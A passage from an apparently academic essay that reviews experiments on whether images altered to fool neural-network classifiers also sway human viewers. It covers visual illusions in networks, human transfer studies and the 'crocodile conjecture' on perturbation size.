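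These results weaken the claim that illusions need rare, specially designed stimuli, because the words and sentences came from ordinary novels. The McGurk effect changes which word people hear, even when they know about the trick, so it is closer to mislabeling than misjudging a length is.

But the effect is far less general than an attack on a network. A strong attack can reduce a standard network's accuracy on small pictures to zero, whereas most listeners still understood most of the altered clips. The experiment also didn't test whether an attacker could choose any word and make people hear it.

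The size of the change is harder to compare because it depends on what counts as the input. A McGurk clip leaves the sound unaltered, so the change is zero if the input is only the sound. If the input is the whole video, the attacker has made a large change by replacing the speaker's mouth movements. The second description is fairer, because people normally use lip movements to understand speech. Guan and Valiant say that their clips are not strictly the human equivalent of adversarial examples, since a clip with mismatched lips and sound doesn't closely resemble anything people usually encounter.

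### Do networks see what we see?

If illusions come from regularities in natural images, we might expect networks that learn from such images to have some of the same illusions. MotionNet does, and in a sense some much larger networks do too, although the evidence is of several kinds.

The clearest resemblance in behaviour comes from generative models, which produce pictures or videos. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026) tested 25 of them on the Thatcher effect. Turning the eyes and mouth upside down in a photograph of a face makes the face look grotesque, but the change is hard to notice when the whole picture is upside down. Fukiage measured how much the change increased each model's prediction error, which is roughly how unlikely a picture is according to the model. The error increased much more for upright faces, just as people notice the change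 more in upright faces.

The match also held for individual pictures. Across 280 pairs of original and altered faces, the best model's scores correlated at 0.84 with human ratings of how unnatural the change looked. Half the pairs were upright and half inverted, so some of that correlation presumably reflects the gap between the two groups. For scenes with wrong shadows, reflections or lighting, the best correlation was 0.64. People noticed small mismatches in the colour of reflections, but these didn't show up in the models' scores.

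Other networks represent the illusion internally, but it doesn't affect their output. In *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, Ranka and Chopra (2026) tested six networks trained to remove noise from pictures, using 35 images in which two patches have the same colour but look different because of their surroundings. All six networks responded differently to the two patches at some internal layer. Switching off the 140 most sensitive channels in one layer of one network weakened the signal later in the network by 43.8%, compared with 4.7% for random channels. Yet inserting the illusion signal into the processing of a normal picture didn't measurably change the output.

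The networks also resemble human vision only in part. In one of them, internal activity closely followed a standard model of human brightness perception on some grey patterns, but the correlation was about zero on the colour images, possibly because the standard model doesn't cover colour. Three networks trained for other tasks, such as labelling pictures, had weaker illusion signals than the denoising networks. This matters more for the argument about adversarial examples, because it suggests that results from networks that restore or generate pictures may not apply to the classifiers that the divergence inference is about.

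Models that can answer questions about pictures pose a further problem, because they may have read about the illusion. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such models on 27 classic illusions and on altered versions with different right answers. For example, two lines that were equal in the original might plainly differ in length in the altered version. GPT-5 was right on 91.72% of the originals but only 4.45% of the altered versions, apparently because it recognised the illusion and gave the answer to the original.

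Memory doesn't explain all of GPT-5's errors. When Sun and colleagues removed the misleading parts, such as the arrowheads, its accuracy still fell from 96.55% to 52.24% between the original and altered pictures, so it was also bad at seeing the differences. Other models seemed to fail for other reasons, and all the models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Still, GPT-5's result is almost the reverse of the human one. People misperceive the Müller-Lyer figure but can learn the right answer, whereas GPT-5 had learned the right answer and gave it regardless of what the picture showed.

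### An attack and an illusion with the same cause

The studies above look for human illusions in networks without connecting them to adversarial attacks. Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) make that connection in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*. They used FlyNet, a network whose 45,669 units are wired like the neurons in a fruit fly's visual system, and added a small classifier that used FlyNet's activity to predict whether an approaching object would hit or miss the fly.

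They fooled this system with a white-box attack that repainted the object's surface until the classifier no longer predicted a collision. They also fooled it with the reverse-phi illusion, which works on people, monkeys and flies. If the light and dark parts of a moving pattern swap places between one frame and the next, the pattern seems to move backwards. FlyNet's predicted chance of a collision dropped sharply at each swap.

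Both ways of fooling the system reverse the same simple signal. Take two neighbouring points in the fly's view, with the inner one nearer the centre, and write C for how much brighter or darker than average a point is. The signal for an approaching object is the average, over time and over all such pairs, of

C_inner(t − τ) · C_outer(t) − C_outer(t − τ) · C_inner(t),

where τ is a short delay. When an object approaches, its image expands. A bright spot at the inner point (C = +1) soon reaches the outer point (C = +1), and the first product is +1. If light and dark are swapped in between, the spot arrives dark (C = −1), the product is −1, and the object seems to be shrinking away.

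The adversarial textures had the same effect without any swap. To check that the network wasn't failing simply because the textures were unfamiliar, Garcia-Duran and colleagues looked for similar textures that restored the right answer, and found some just as unlike the training textures. Without using the network, they also designed textures to reverse this one signal, and these were enough to make the network fail.

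This is the best evidence so far that an adversarial attack and an illusion can be the same kind of failure. But it comes from a model of a fly, and the link to living flies is still a hypothesis. The shared weakness is also in motion detection, a stage of processing well before anything like a concept.

### What shared illusions would and wouldn't show

If a network and a person have the same illusion, they probably rely on some of the same regularities in images. That counts in the network's favour when testing whether it errs where humans do, and it makes it harder to argue that networks process pictures in a wholly alien way. It is much weaker evidence about concepts. MotionNet makes the human mistake about the thin rhombus, but it has no concept of a rhombus, since it can only sort tiny clips into 64 combinations of speed and direction.

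The same is true of animals. Amir and Firestone collect evidence that a range of other species see the Müller-Lyer illusion, as do people born blind who later gain their sight. It would be odd to conclude that all those animals have the concept of length that a person uses when measuring with a ruler.

The absence of an illusion wouldn't show that a concept was alien either. In the formula for perceived speed, an observer with almost perfect measurements has an S close to zero, so v′ is almost equal to v. Such an observer would hardly be fooled by fog, but it could still mean what we mean by "fast".

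Shared illusions also don't cancel the errors that people and networks don't share. A network could have every illusion that people have and still call the altered panda a gibbon, and the divergence inference relies on errors like that one. To answer the inference, a defender of the human-error reply would need a result like the fly one, but for object recognition, with evidence that the changes that make a network label a panda a gibbon exploit a weakness that human vision also has.

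## Do images altered to fool networks also sway people?

The most direct way to look for a weakness that people and networks share in object recognition is to show people images altered to fool networks. This is a transfer attack with a person as the target. Experiments since 2018 have found that people lean slightly towards the label the attacker chose, but what this means depends a good deal on the task they were given.

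### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, designed their attack to have the best chance of working on people. A change that fools several networks is more likely to fool another one, so they computed each change on ten networks at once. They also gave the networks an extra first layer that blurred the outer parts of the picture roughly as the eye does, to keep the attack from relying on details that a viewer couldn't see.

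Thirty-eight people sat in front of a screen and sorted pictures into two related classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, before a burst of high-contrast random patterns replaced it. At that speed people make mistakes even with ordinary photographs, so a small influence is easier to detect. In a session on cats and dogs, the pictures were of four kinds:

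- an ordinary photograph, for instance of a cat
- the same photograph altered so that networks would label it a dog, with a budget of 32/255
- the photograph with the same alteration turned upside down
- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, altered towards either "cat" or "dog" with a budget of 40/255

These budgets are eight to ten times the usual 4/255 in ImageNet tests. People could see the alterations, but with unlimited time they would generally still recognise the original subject.

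The upside-down alteration is a control that distorts the picture as much as the real attack but no longer lines up with what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues tested it on two networks they had not used to compute the attack. The upside-down version changed these networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of pictures, while the real attacks succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time.

The aeroplane pictures made up what Elsayed and colleagues call the "false" condition, in which viewers had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane. If the alteration only degraded the picture, it would favour neither answer, and people would pick the attacker's choice about half the time. They picked it more than half the time in all three groups of classes. The effect was strongest for spiders and snakes and weakest for vegetables. It was clear in people's faster responses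 but not in their slowest ones.

Errors also rose when the right answer was available. The 38 people produced 91 sets of results because many sorted more than one pair of classes. In 61 of the 91, accuracy was lower with the real alteration than with the upside-down one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an average increase in errors of between 4 and 9 percentage points. Its first experiment reuses the 2018 data, and all seven original researchers are among the authors, so it doesn't count as a replication.

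Wichmann and Geirhos, who deny that people have adversarial examples, object that these conditions were extreme. People were right only about 75% of the time on the unaltered pictures, where guessing would give 50%. The two classes were always closely related, and the pictures were large enough to reach into peripheral vision. Wichmann and Geirhos think these choices were sensible for studying a small effect, but they don't think we can learn much about normal object recognition from the experiment. To be convinced, they would want people to choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking straight at an altered picture of bananas for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, with no pixel value changed by more than 1% of its range.

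This limits what the 2018 experiment can show, but it doesn't explain the false condition. People are easier to sway when they are hurried and can't see well, yet that alone doesn't make them favour "dog" over "cat" when looking at an aeroplane.

The rise in errors is harder to interpret. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the test on cats and dogs with about 50 new people and no time limit, and the error rate was still 13.5% with the real alteration and 8.9% with the control. They take this as a sign that large alterations may hide parts of the picture that people need, such as the shape of an ear. If so, some of the original effect came from hiding those parts, which would do little to support the human-error reply.

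The experiment also doesn't show why people do so much better with more time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback between stages of visual processing, which the attacked networks lacked, may make people truly more robust. Alternatively, people with more time may still be vulnerable to different adversarial examples, which an attack computed on this kind of network can't find.

### Guessing the network's label

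Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people could work out how a network had labelled a picture. Five of their eight experiments used "fooling images", patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels as, say, a bagel or a pinwheel. These are adversarial examples only in the broad sense, since they are built from scratch rather than by altering a natural picture. Their creators had called some of them "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which Zhou and Firestone doubted.

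The experiments ran online, most with 200 people each. In most of them, participants were told that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and were asked to guess the answers. In the simplest version, they saw one of 48 patterns and chose between the network's label for it and a label belonging to another pattern. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance.

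Agreement was lower in most of the other experiments. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, went back to the data and calculated the average for each one:

| What people chose between | Agreement with the network | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random label | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
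| 48 labels, guessing the network's | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight patterns like television static, to match a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Nine digits, for an altered handwritten digit | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Two labels, for a photograph with a patch of noise | 73.5% | 50% |
| Two labels, for an object with an altered surface | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone had mostly reported a different figure, the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. That share was 88% and 90% in the two experiments with 48 labels, but two matches were enough to count, because a person guessing at random on 48 patterns would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people who had exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues point out that blindfolded people would score about 45% by this measure, since about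 26% of them would get two or more matches and 37% would get exactly one (26 + 37/2). None of the 335 real participants agreed with the network on even half of the patterns.

Firestone reviewed a draft of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his comments. He replied that the patterns can't be totally unrecognisable if nearly everyone does better than chance, just as a diet isn't completely useless if 95% of the people on it lose weight, even if most of them lose very little. Both his argument and the criticism seem right. One measure is how many people beat chance and the other is by how much, and together they suggest that most people saw something in the patterns, but not very much.

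Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own to find out where the agreement came from. The network labeled one pattern, a glowing orange curve, "volcano". When the other options were random, people may have picked "volcano" because nothing else on the list was orange and curved. So the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" instead. Across ten such patterns, agreement fell from 49.8% with random options to 28.5% with competing ones. Chance was 25%.

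The choice of pattern also mattered. A separate group of 100 people picked the most and least convincing of five patterns that a network had put in the same class. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the most convincing patterns and below chance for the least convincing, although the network was equally confident about both. With newly made patterns resembling television static, people performed at chance overall and did not do reliably better on any single pattern.

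Firestone objected that the researchers who chose the competing labels see as other humans do, so they naturally picked labels that other people would like too. This is a fair complaint about the volcano test, which shows that people can think of better labels than the network's, though the network's label might still fit the pattern to some degree. However, Firestone accepted that people really did perform at chance with static, and suggested that the limits of human eyesight might explain it.

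In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 patterns to which ten networks confidently gave the same label, reasoning that such patterns might also mean something to people. People's agreement with the networks was again above chance with random options, but below chance with competing options. Even on patterns where two networks would agree more than 90% of the time, a network and a person agreed only about 10% of the time. People agreed with one another more often than that, so they weren't guessing at random.

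None of this shows people making the network's mistake. Parents can often predict that a toddler will call a fox a dog without mistaking it for one themselves. Wichmann and Geirhos also distinguish anticipating an error from being susceptible to it. In the "What is this?" version, people gave their own label and agreed with the network just as often. But they had to choose one of the 48 labels and couldn't say that the pattern was a meaningless blob, so this version doesn't show them making the mistake either.

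Zhou and Firestone largely accept this. They compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A classifier limited to its list of labels can't express that difference, so calling a yellow blob a bagel counts only weakly against it. This defense doesn't cover the altered panda, because the classifier had a correct label available.

Zhou and Firestone doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture, even if "gibbon" were one of only two options. They think the reason may be the limits of the eye or the screen rather than how people classify objects, because some alterations are too small to change any pixel value that a monitor displays. Dujmović and colleagues answer that networks also fail when an attacker changes an object's colours or turns it to an odd angle, and people can see those changes. Limited eyesight may therefore explain why people resist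 some attacks, but it can't explain why they resist all of them.

### Two versions of one picture, with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested for small influences without limiting how long people could look. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for example, which one looked more like a cat. Both versions plainly showed the same thing, so people couldn't choose based on the subject of the photograph, and even a faint effect of the alterations could show up in their choices.

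The attack used six networks together. People at home sit at different distances and angles from their screens, so the researchers computed alterations that would still work after the picture was rotated, resized or shifted. They used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, which are close to those in ordinary attacks on networks. In three experiments, they varied how the two versions differed:

| The two versions of the photograph | Participants | Choices in the network's direction, above 50% |
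|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like to networks | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
| Another subject altered towards "cat", or with that alteration mirrored | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| Another subject altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and cats were one of several classes in each experiment. The effect grew with the perturbation budget but was already detectable at 2/255.

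Each design has a weakness that another design addresses. Making a cat more cat-like might just sharpen the picture, and people may prefer sharper pictures. The mirrored alteration rules this out because it is the same pattern flipped, but it may be easier or harder to see against the picture than the original. Veerabadran and colleagues found that the real alterations looked more distorted than the mirrored ones, although another test suggested that people weren't basing their choices on this.

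The cat-or-truck design deals with both problems. People saw the same two pictures each time, and they tended to switch their choice when the question changed from "more cat-like" to "more truck-like". A general preference for the sharper or the more distorted picture couldn't produce that switch. The drawback is that the question makes little sense. People who have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looks more like a cat may interpret the question in different ways.

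A viewer can also judge one picture more truck-like than another without seeing a truck in either. Suppose a photograph of a cat gives a viewer 100 units of evidence for "cat" and 1 for "truck", and an alteration raises the truck evidence to 2. A viewer comparing the two versions has some reason to call the altered one more truck-like, but a viewer asked what each version shows will answer "cat" both times. To change that answer, an attacker would have to raise the truck evidence above the cat evidence, as attackers routinely do with standard networks.

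The results are consistent with this. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single altered photographs and asked for the right class, people made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. In the cat-or-truck design at 2/255, people chose in the attacker's direction 52% of the time. A network that had played no part in computing the attack did so 85.3% of the time.

The gap is larger than it looks from those percentages. If we treat the variation from trial to trial as a bell curve, 52% corresponds to a shift of about 0.05 standard deviations and 85.3% to about 1.05. By this rough measure, the same alterations moved the network around twenty times as far as they moved people. Inattention accounts for little of the difference. Even if people had answered one question in five at random, their figure for the rest would be only 52.5%.

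A live demonstration can make the effect seem larger. In *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* (2023), a talk on these results, Sohl-Dickstein showed an audience one pair of pictures altered with the smallest budget and asked which looked more like a cat. Sohl-Dickstein estimated that about 50% more hands went up for the one altered towards "cat", a split of 60 to 40. The 52% in the experiment is only about 8% more votes. The pair in the talk may have been unusually effective, and seeing their neighbours' hands may have swayed some people.

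The smallest budget, 2/255, is about 0.8% of the range, which is within the limit Wichmann and Geirhos set for their crocodile test. People also had more than enough time. But the experiment doesn't refute their conjecture, because nobody had to mistake one thing for another. A tiny change could make the bananas look very slightly more like a crocodile without making anyone see one.

### Edges and shape

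Elsayed and colleagues had noticed informally that many of their alterations broke up or strengthened the edges of objects, while others changed an object's texture. Veerabadran and colleagues compared two kinds of network to investigate what in the alterations people were responding to. Convolutional networks build up their answer from small neighbouring patches of the picture, somewhat as the early stages of human vision do. Self-attention networks let distant parts of the picture influence one another directly and tend to rely more on shape.

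The researchers used each kind of network to alter the same photograph towards the same wrong class, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a 255-point scale, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. People chose the self-attention version 60 to 63% of the time. Its alterations contained more edges, often along outlines already in the picture. People were also somewhat more likely to choose a version when its alteration had stronger edges.

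This suggests that people respond to an alteration partly because it changes the apparent shape of things, as we would expect if human vision relies heavily on shape. The evidence isn't strong, because the correlation between edges and people's choices was only 0.16 and the two kinds of network differed little in how much they relied on shape. When Veerabadran and colleagues tested each kind's alterations separately in the cat-or-truck design, people followed the convolutional ones 51.5% of the time and the self-attention ones 52.5%, which was not a reliable difference.

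If shape is the main cue, the result only partly supports the human-error reply. A slightly altered outline could reasonably mislead anyone who recognises animals by their shape, so an error based on it would look like a human one. But the divergence inference rests on alterations that seem like meaningless speckle, and a finding about outlines is little evidence about those.

### A shared direction without comparable strength

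No one seems to have repeated these experiments directly between 2024 and late 2026, so the evidence that small perturbations affect people still comes mainly from one group. In related work, *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) collected answers from 246 people about nearly 20,000 artificial digits, generated at points where networks were uncertain or disagreed. The result was a large set of images that people read in different ways, but the study didn't test small changes to natural photographs.

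Other studies used robust networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated from a small test that people score only about 90% on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, because some no longer fit their original labels. Reznik and colleagues, however, built pictures to make two robust networks disagree and found that neither network predicted people's choices better than chance.

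These results give the human-error reply some support. An alteration towards "cat" has a small but consistent effect on people, in the direction that the networks' answers predict. If attacks exploited only differences irrelevant to the concept people use, as the divergence inference holds, the alteration would affect people no more than its mirror image does. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) similarly argues that alterations from ordinary attacks contain features that people can identify, even when nobody designed them to. So at least some of what looks like noise carries information that human vision also picks up.

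Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They doubt that the effect arises because networks resemble the brain's anatomy, since self-attention networks are built quite differently from the visual cortex and their alterations work on people at least as well as those from other networks. This would fit Ilyas and colleagues' finding that attacks exploit real patterns in photographs. People may detect some of these patterns but give them very little weight, although that finding seemed to suggest that people were blind to them all.

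However, to find alterations that influenced people at all, the researchers selected for ones that fooled several networks at once and still worked after the image was rotated or resized. An attack on a single network needn't do either, and some attacks exploit flaws that even a retrained copy of the same network doesn't have. The experiments therefore show a shared influence only for the kind of alteration most likely to mean something to people, and there is no reason to assume it for other kinds.

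The strength of the effect gives the reply much less support. In the networks that people have tested, a pattern that barely affects which of two omelette pictures a person chooses can determine how the network labels the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues offer several possible reasons for this gap: people learn from a richer world than a collection of photographs, use their eyes for much more than labelling, perceive scenes in three dimensions, and have feedback connections that most of these networks lack. A defender of the reply could say that these are differences in training and equipment, and that a network with the same advantages would give the misleading patterns as little weight as people do. That may be true, but it is a prediction about networks other than the ones tested.

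Defenders of the strong version of the reply therefore need a small change to an image that makes an unhurried person name the wrong object, not one that only slightly biases their choice.

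## How small a change can make people see a different object?

Small changes to an image can make people see a different object, if we are fairly generous about what counts as small. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) used changes designed with robust networks, instead of standard ones, to make most people name the wrong animal in a photograph. How much this supports the reply that humans make similar errors depends on how large the changes were compared with those that fool networks, and on whether the people who saw them were really mistaken.

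### Changes designed with robust networks

Researchers had some reason to expect robust networks to work better. People can often recognize something in the changes that fool these networks, and recordings from monkeys had suggested that the networks resemble the visual brain more closely than standard ones do. A large enough change can still fool a robust network, and if the network is a good model of human vision, the same change should fool people too.

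Gaziv and colleagues used photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph they computed one change meant to push a network away from the right answer, and eight more, each meant to push it towards a different wrong answer. They did this with four networks of the same design, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. No experimenter edited the resulting images by hand.

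They then showed the altered photographs to 119 people online. Each photograph appeared in the centre of the screen for 200 milliseconds, with no burst of random patterns afterwards. Nine buttons then appeared, in a new arrangement each time, and people could take as long as they liked to press one.

The network trained with a budget of 3 gave the best results. When images were changed using this network, by an L2 length of up to 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original animal. When the changes were meant to make people see a particular animal, people named that animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect on people.

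The 90% figure is less impressive than the 60%. People had to press one of the nine buttons, so a change that only made the frog unrecognizable would count as a success, and they got about 12% of the unaltered photographs wrong anyway. But making the frog unrecognizable wouldn't lead people to agree on "dog", so the 60% is stronger evidence that they saw a different object.

The size of the change alone doesn't explain the effect either. The supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the published version of the paper, describes a test with random noise of the same L2 length. People's error rate was 11.6% on clean photographs and 13.4% on noisy ones, a difference within the margin of error. Gaziv and colleagues also tried faintly blending in a real photograph of the target animal. A change of 30 goes roughly a quarter of the way from one ordinary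 photograph to another. Mixing a faint dog into a photograph of a frog didn't make people more likely to say "dog".

The effect didn't depend on a special set of starting pictures. People named the chosen target 51% of the time when the method started from photographs of the same animals from another source, and 55% of the time when it started from miscellaneous pictures from the internet and social media. Starting from random noise gave 70%, but noise contains no animal that people could see instead, and the pictures weren't convincing for some targets. The method also worked, though less well on average, for targets outside the original nine, such as koalas and lobsters.

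People can only be tested with transfer attacks, so for comparison Gaziv and colleagues tried the changes on a second robust network. It had the same design as the network used to create the changes, but its training started from different random numbers. People needed changes about twice as large to make errors as often as this second network did. The true gap may be smaller, because transfer attacks work better between similar networks, and these two were very similar.

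The gap between people and standard networks is much larger. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports attacks on two standard networks trained to distinguish 200 bird species. When the attacks could change each pixel value by at most one step out of 255, the networks classified fewer than 0.2% of the photographs correctly. In a picture of this size, that change has an L2 length of at most 1.5, about a twentieth of the budget at which people nearly always abandoned the right answer. The comparison is rough because bird species are harder to tell apart than dogs and frogs, and the attacker had full access to the networks. Still, the objection that human exploits need much larger changes remains strong for standard networks, though it is now much weaker for robust ones.

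### The crocodile conjecture on the same scale

Wichmann and Geirhos call their claim about the bananas the crocodile conjecture. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, it says that no change d with

‖d‖∞ ≤ 0.01

will make people classify the bananas as a crocodile. They don't think the bananas are special. They believe that no tiny change can turn an arbitrary picture into an arbitrary other category for a human viewer, because people rely heavily on shape and a tiny change can't do much to an outline.

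They add that they would love to be proven wrong, and that they would accept a test in which people choose between "banana" and "crocodile" after looking directly at the picture for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. The experiment by Gaziv and colleagues comes close to this. Their viewers looked at the centre of the picture for 200 milliseconds, the starting photographs were ordinary, and the researchers chose the targets in advance. Viewers had nine options instead of two, which if anything makes the result more impressive.

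The problem is the size of the change. Gaziv and colleagues limited its L2 length, while the conjecture limits the change to each pixel value. For a picture with n values, the two measures are related by

‖d‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖d‖∞.

The two sides are equal when every value changes by the same amount. Here n is 150,528 and its square root is about 388, so a change that stays within 1% everywhere has an L2 length of at most 0.01 × 388, or about 3.9. A budget of 30 is nearly eight times that. A change of length 30 must move some values by at least 30/388, or 7.7% of the range, even if the attacker spreads it evenly. That is about 20 steps out of 255, compared with the two and a half that the conjecture allows.

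An attacker with an L2 budget doesn't have to spread the change evenly. With a budget of 30, the attacker could leave nine-tenths of the values alone and move the rest by about a quarter of their range. That would be enough to redraw parts of an outline, which Wichmann and Geirhos think a tiny change can't do. When Gaziv and colleagues limited the change to each pixel value instead, the pictures looked much the same to them, but networks trained against such attacks were considerably worse at steering people towards a target.

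So the 2023 result fits the conjecture quite well. Any change of at most 1% per value has an L2 length of at most 3.9, and Gaziv and colleagues tested budgets as low as 0.1. They calculated that people began to name the chosen target more than 10% of the time only at a budget of about 9.

This doesn't prove the conjecture, because it covers only the changes their method found. They describe their figures as lower bounds on human vulnerability, since their networks are imperfect models of human vision and a better model might yield smaller changes that work. They also tested only one network design.

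Nothing in human vision is known to change at the 1% limit. It is a size of change with which Wichmann and Geirhos could make a standard network classify an image as a crocodile, so the conjecture amounts to saying that people don't have this weakness at the scale where standard networks do. That may well be true, but people could still have a similar weakness at 8%, and a defender of the human-error reply could say that the difference between 1% and 8% is one of degree.

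### What "imperceptible" can mean

Whether that defence works depends on what the larger changes look like. Researchers often call attacks on networks imperceptible, but they can mean quite different things by the word.

In the strictest sense, a change is small if nobody can tell that the picture has been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* also tested this, with 330 people who had seen examples of altered pictures and knew what to look for. Each person judged whether each of 50 bird pictures had been altered. People did poorly when pixel values had moved by at most one or two steps out of 255. They noticed the alteration more often than not at four steps, and over 80% of the time at eight. The conjecture's limit of two and a half steps is therefore close to the point where people start to notice.

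That point depends on the picture and the kind of change. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test with portraits in which people were right only 60.8% of the time at eight steps and 88.3% at sixteen. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) mentions a pilot experiment in which people couldn't detect noise with an L2 length of 5. That would be about three steps per value in the pictures that Gaziv and colleagues used.

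People also call a change imperceptible when viewers can see it but think nothing of it. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that someone who saw the traces of an attack might dismiss them as a harmless fault in the image. Random noise with an L2 length of 30 is an example. It changes a typical pixel value by about 20 steps, which people would almost certainly notice, yet they still name the right animal. Gaziv and colleagues used this result to decide what counted as a small change, so their limit of 30 marks how much visible noise people can ignore.

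The changes designed with robust networks go further, because they alter what the object looks like. *L-WISE* (2024), which uses similar changes to help people learn difficult categories, describes the added features as "hallucinations" that the network and the viewer share. In one of its pictures, what looks like an entire extra antelope appears in the foreground. A change like that is perceptible even if it is small when measured in pixels.

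So people and standard networks differ in more than degree. A standard network can mistake a panda for a gibbon because of a change that people can't detect. In the experiments so far, an undetectable change has at most slightly shifted people's choice between two versions of a picture, as in the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found. The changes that made most people name a different animal gave the picture some of that animal's features.

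### Is the viewer mistaken?

If someone paints a dog over a photograph of a frog, a viewer who says "dog" hasn't made a mistake. Wichmann and Geirhos make much the same point about an attacker who replaces the bananas in a picture with a crocodile. Gaziv and colleagues may have done something similar with smaller changes, in which case the people who said "dog" were correctly reporting what the altered picture shows.

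The supplement contains some evidence for this. When people saw pictures altered with an L2 budget of 20 for 100 to 800 milliseconds, longer viewing made little difference to how often they chose something other than the original animal. If these answers had been hasty mistakes, more time should have made them less common. That makes them seem more like correct descriptions of a changed picture, although they could also be the result of a persistent illusion, as in the Müller-Lyer figure, where equal lines still look unequal after a longer look.

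On the other hand, no dog was in front of the camera, so anyone who concludes that one was is wrong. The change that misled them covered less than a quarter of the distance to an ordinary photograph of something else. People who answer "a dog" are therefore right if we ask what the image looks like, but wrong if we ask what the photographer saw.

We should judge the network by the same standard as people. If a changed picture now looks like a dog to people, a robust network that answers "dog" is either right or making the same mistake they are. Either way, its answer doesn't suggest that its concept of a dog is alien. The divergence inference needs changes that alter the network's answer but not people's, and some of the changes that alter a robust network's answer also alter people's.

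Bartoldson and colleagues tried to find out how many attacked pictures people no longer see as the original object. Their best robust network got 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures wrong under attack, with a budget of 8/255. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 pictures, or 28%, were invalid.

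Some of the invalid pictures no longer showed any clear object. But for 39% of them, or about 280, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network. The standard test had counted these labels as errors by the network. Bartoldson and colleagues call these pictures deceptive, and many of them seem to show a clear animal or vehicle of the wrong kind.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack modestly, from 73.71% to 79.49%. The other 1,902 errors were on pictures where the original object remained recognisable by the researchers' rule, so most of this network's failures are still failures by human standards.

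The 28% is also uncertain because the labellers were few and knew what the study was about. The network got about 630 of the 10,000 pictures wrong even without an attack, so some of the invalid pictures may have been hard to begin with. But the attack did make a difference, since people's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions.

These pictures come closer to the crocodile conjecture than those of Gaziv and colleagues because no pixel value changed by more than eight steps, but that is still about three times the conjecture's limit. The pictures are also only 32 pixels wide, which leaves little detail that could conflict with a false outline. The invalid ones make up about 7% of the test set, whereas the conjecture is about what an attacker can do to any picture.

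In deceptive pictures, people change their answer along with the network. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse of an ordinary attack, in which a large change ruins the picture for people but the network keeps the correct label. Instead of keeping the change below a limit and looking for a new answer, the attacker keeps it above a limit and looks for the old one:

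‖d‖₂ > ε, with f(x + d) = f(x).

In a pilot study, five people tried to label CIFAR-10 pictures altered in this way. They could also answer "cannot tell".

| L2 length of the change | People's correct answers | People's "cannot tell" answers | Network's correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 7% | 100% |
| 5 | 63% | 11% | 100% |
| 8 | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| 16 | 8% | 83% | 100% |

Each row for altered pictures has only 12 to 19 answers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the trend is clear. In these small pictures, a change of length 16 amounts to about 74 steps per value. The object is then lost in coloured noise, but the network still labels it with almost total confidence.

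The label of the original photograph is a poor standard for judging answers once changes get large. By that standard, the network is right here and the people are wrong, even though "cannot tell" is the sensible answer to a picture of coloured noise. Researchers who use it will count people as fooled when they describe an altered picture correctly, and will credit a network for recognising something that is no longer visible. A study that used only this standard could make people look much more like fragile networks than they are.

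### Can training remove the alien part?

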